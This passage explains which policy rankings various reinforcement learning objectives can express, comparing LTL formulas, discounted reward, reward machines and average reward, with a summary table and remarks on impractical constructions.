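Suppose each policy leaves home with some probability α at each step. Under G home, the policy with α = 0 is best and all the others are equally bad. No discounted reward gives this ranking, because a small change in α changes a discounted return only slightly, whatever the rewards are. If all policies with α above 0 had the same return, the policy with α = 0 would have it too. A reward machine adds memory but doesn't help, because the obstacle is discounting. The same jump in value at α = 0 makes it impossible to choose reliably between a perfect brake and a nearly perfect one.

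Conversely, ordinary rewards can rank the three delivery robots and LTL cannot. The table puts these results together.

| Objective | A ranking it can state | A ranking it cannot state |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | never leaving above every policy that might leave | delivery above near miss above no attempt |
| discounted reward, with or without a reward machine | delivery above near miss above no attempt | never leaving above every policy that might leave, with the rest tied |
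| average reward without memory | both of these | one early delivery above none, if both robots then stay at the dock forever |
| any score per run | all of these | a success probability of at least 0.5 above anything less, with no other differences |

The 17 languages do not include average reward with a reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* reports that this combination can replace any LTL formula without changing which policies are optimal. The reward machine's memory also removes the problem with early deliveries.

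Some of the positive results are impractical. For example, a single discounted return can express any assignment of scores to runs if the designer may apply an arbitrary function to it. In an environment with ten possible transitions, the proof gives them the rewards 0 to 9 and uses a discount factor below 0.1. The return then works like a decimal number whose digits record the whole run, so the function can recover the run from it, but this requires infinite precision. Another result uses a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which can require 2,500 functions in a grid of 25 cells with four actions.

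Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive languages is practical to optimize in general, but they did not study how hard each one is to learn. Their negative results also hold for agents with memory, since a ranking of all policies includes the memoryless ones, but some of their positive results do not. Some languages near the top of their comparison rank policies by how often they make each transition, with discounting. Two policies with memory can have the same discounted frequencies but make the transitions in different orders, and a reward machine can reward those orders differently.
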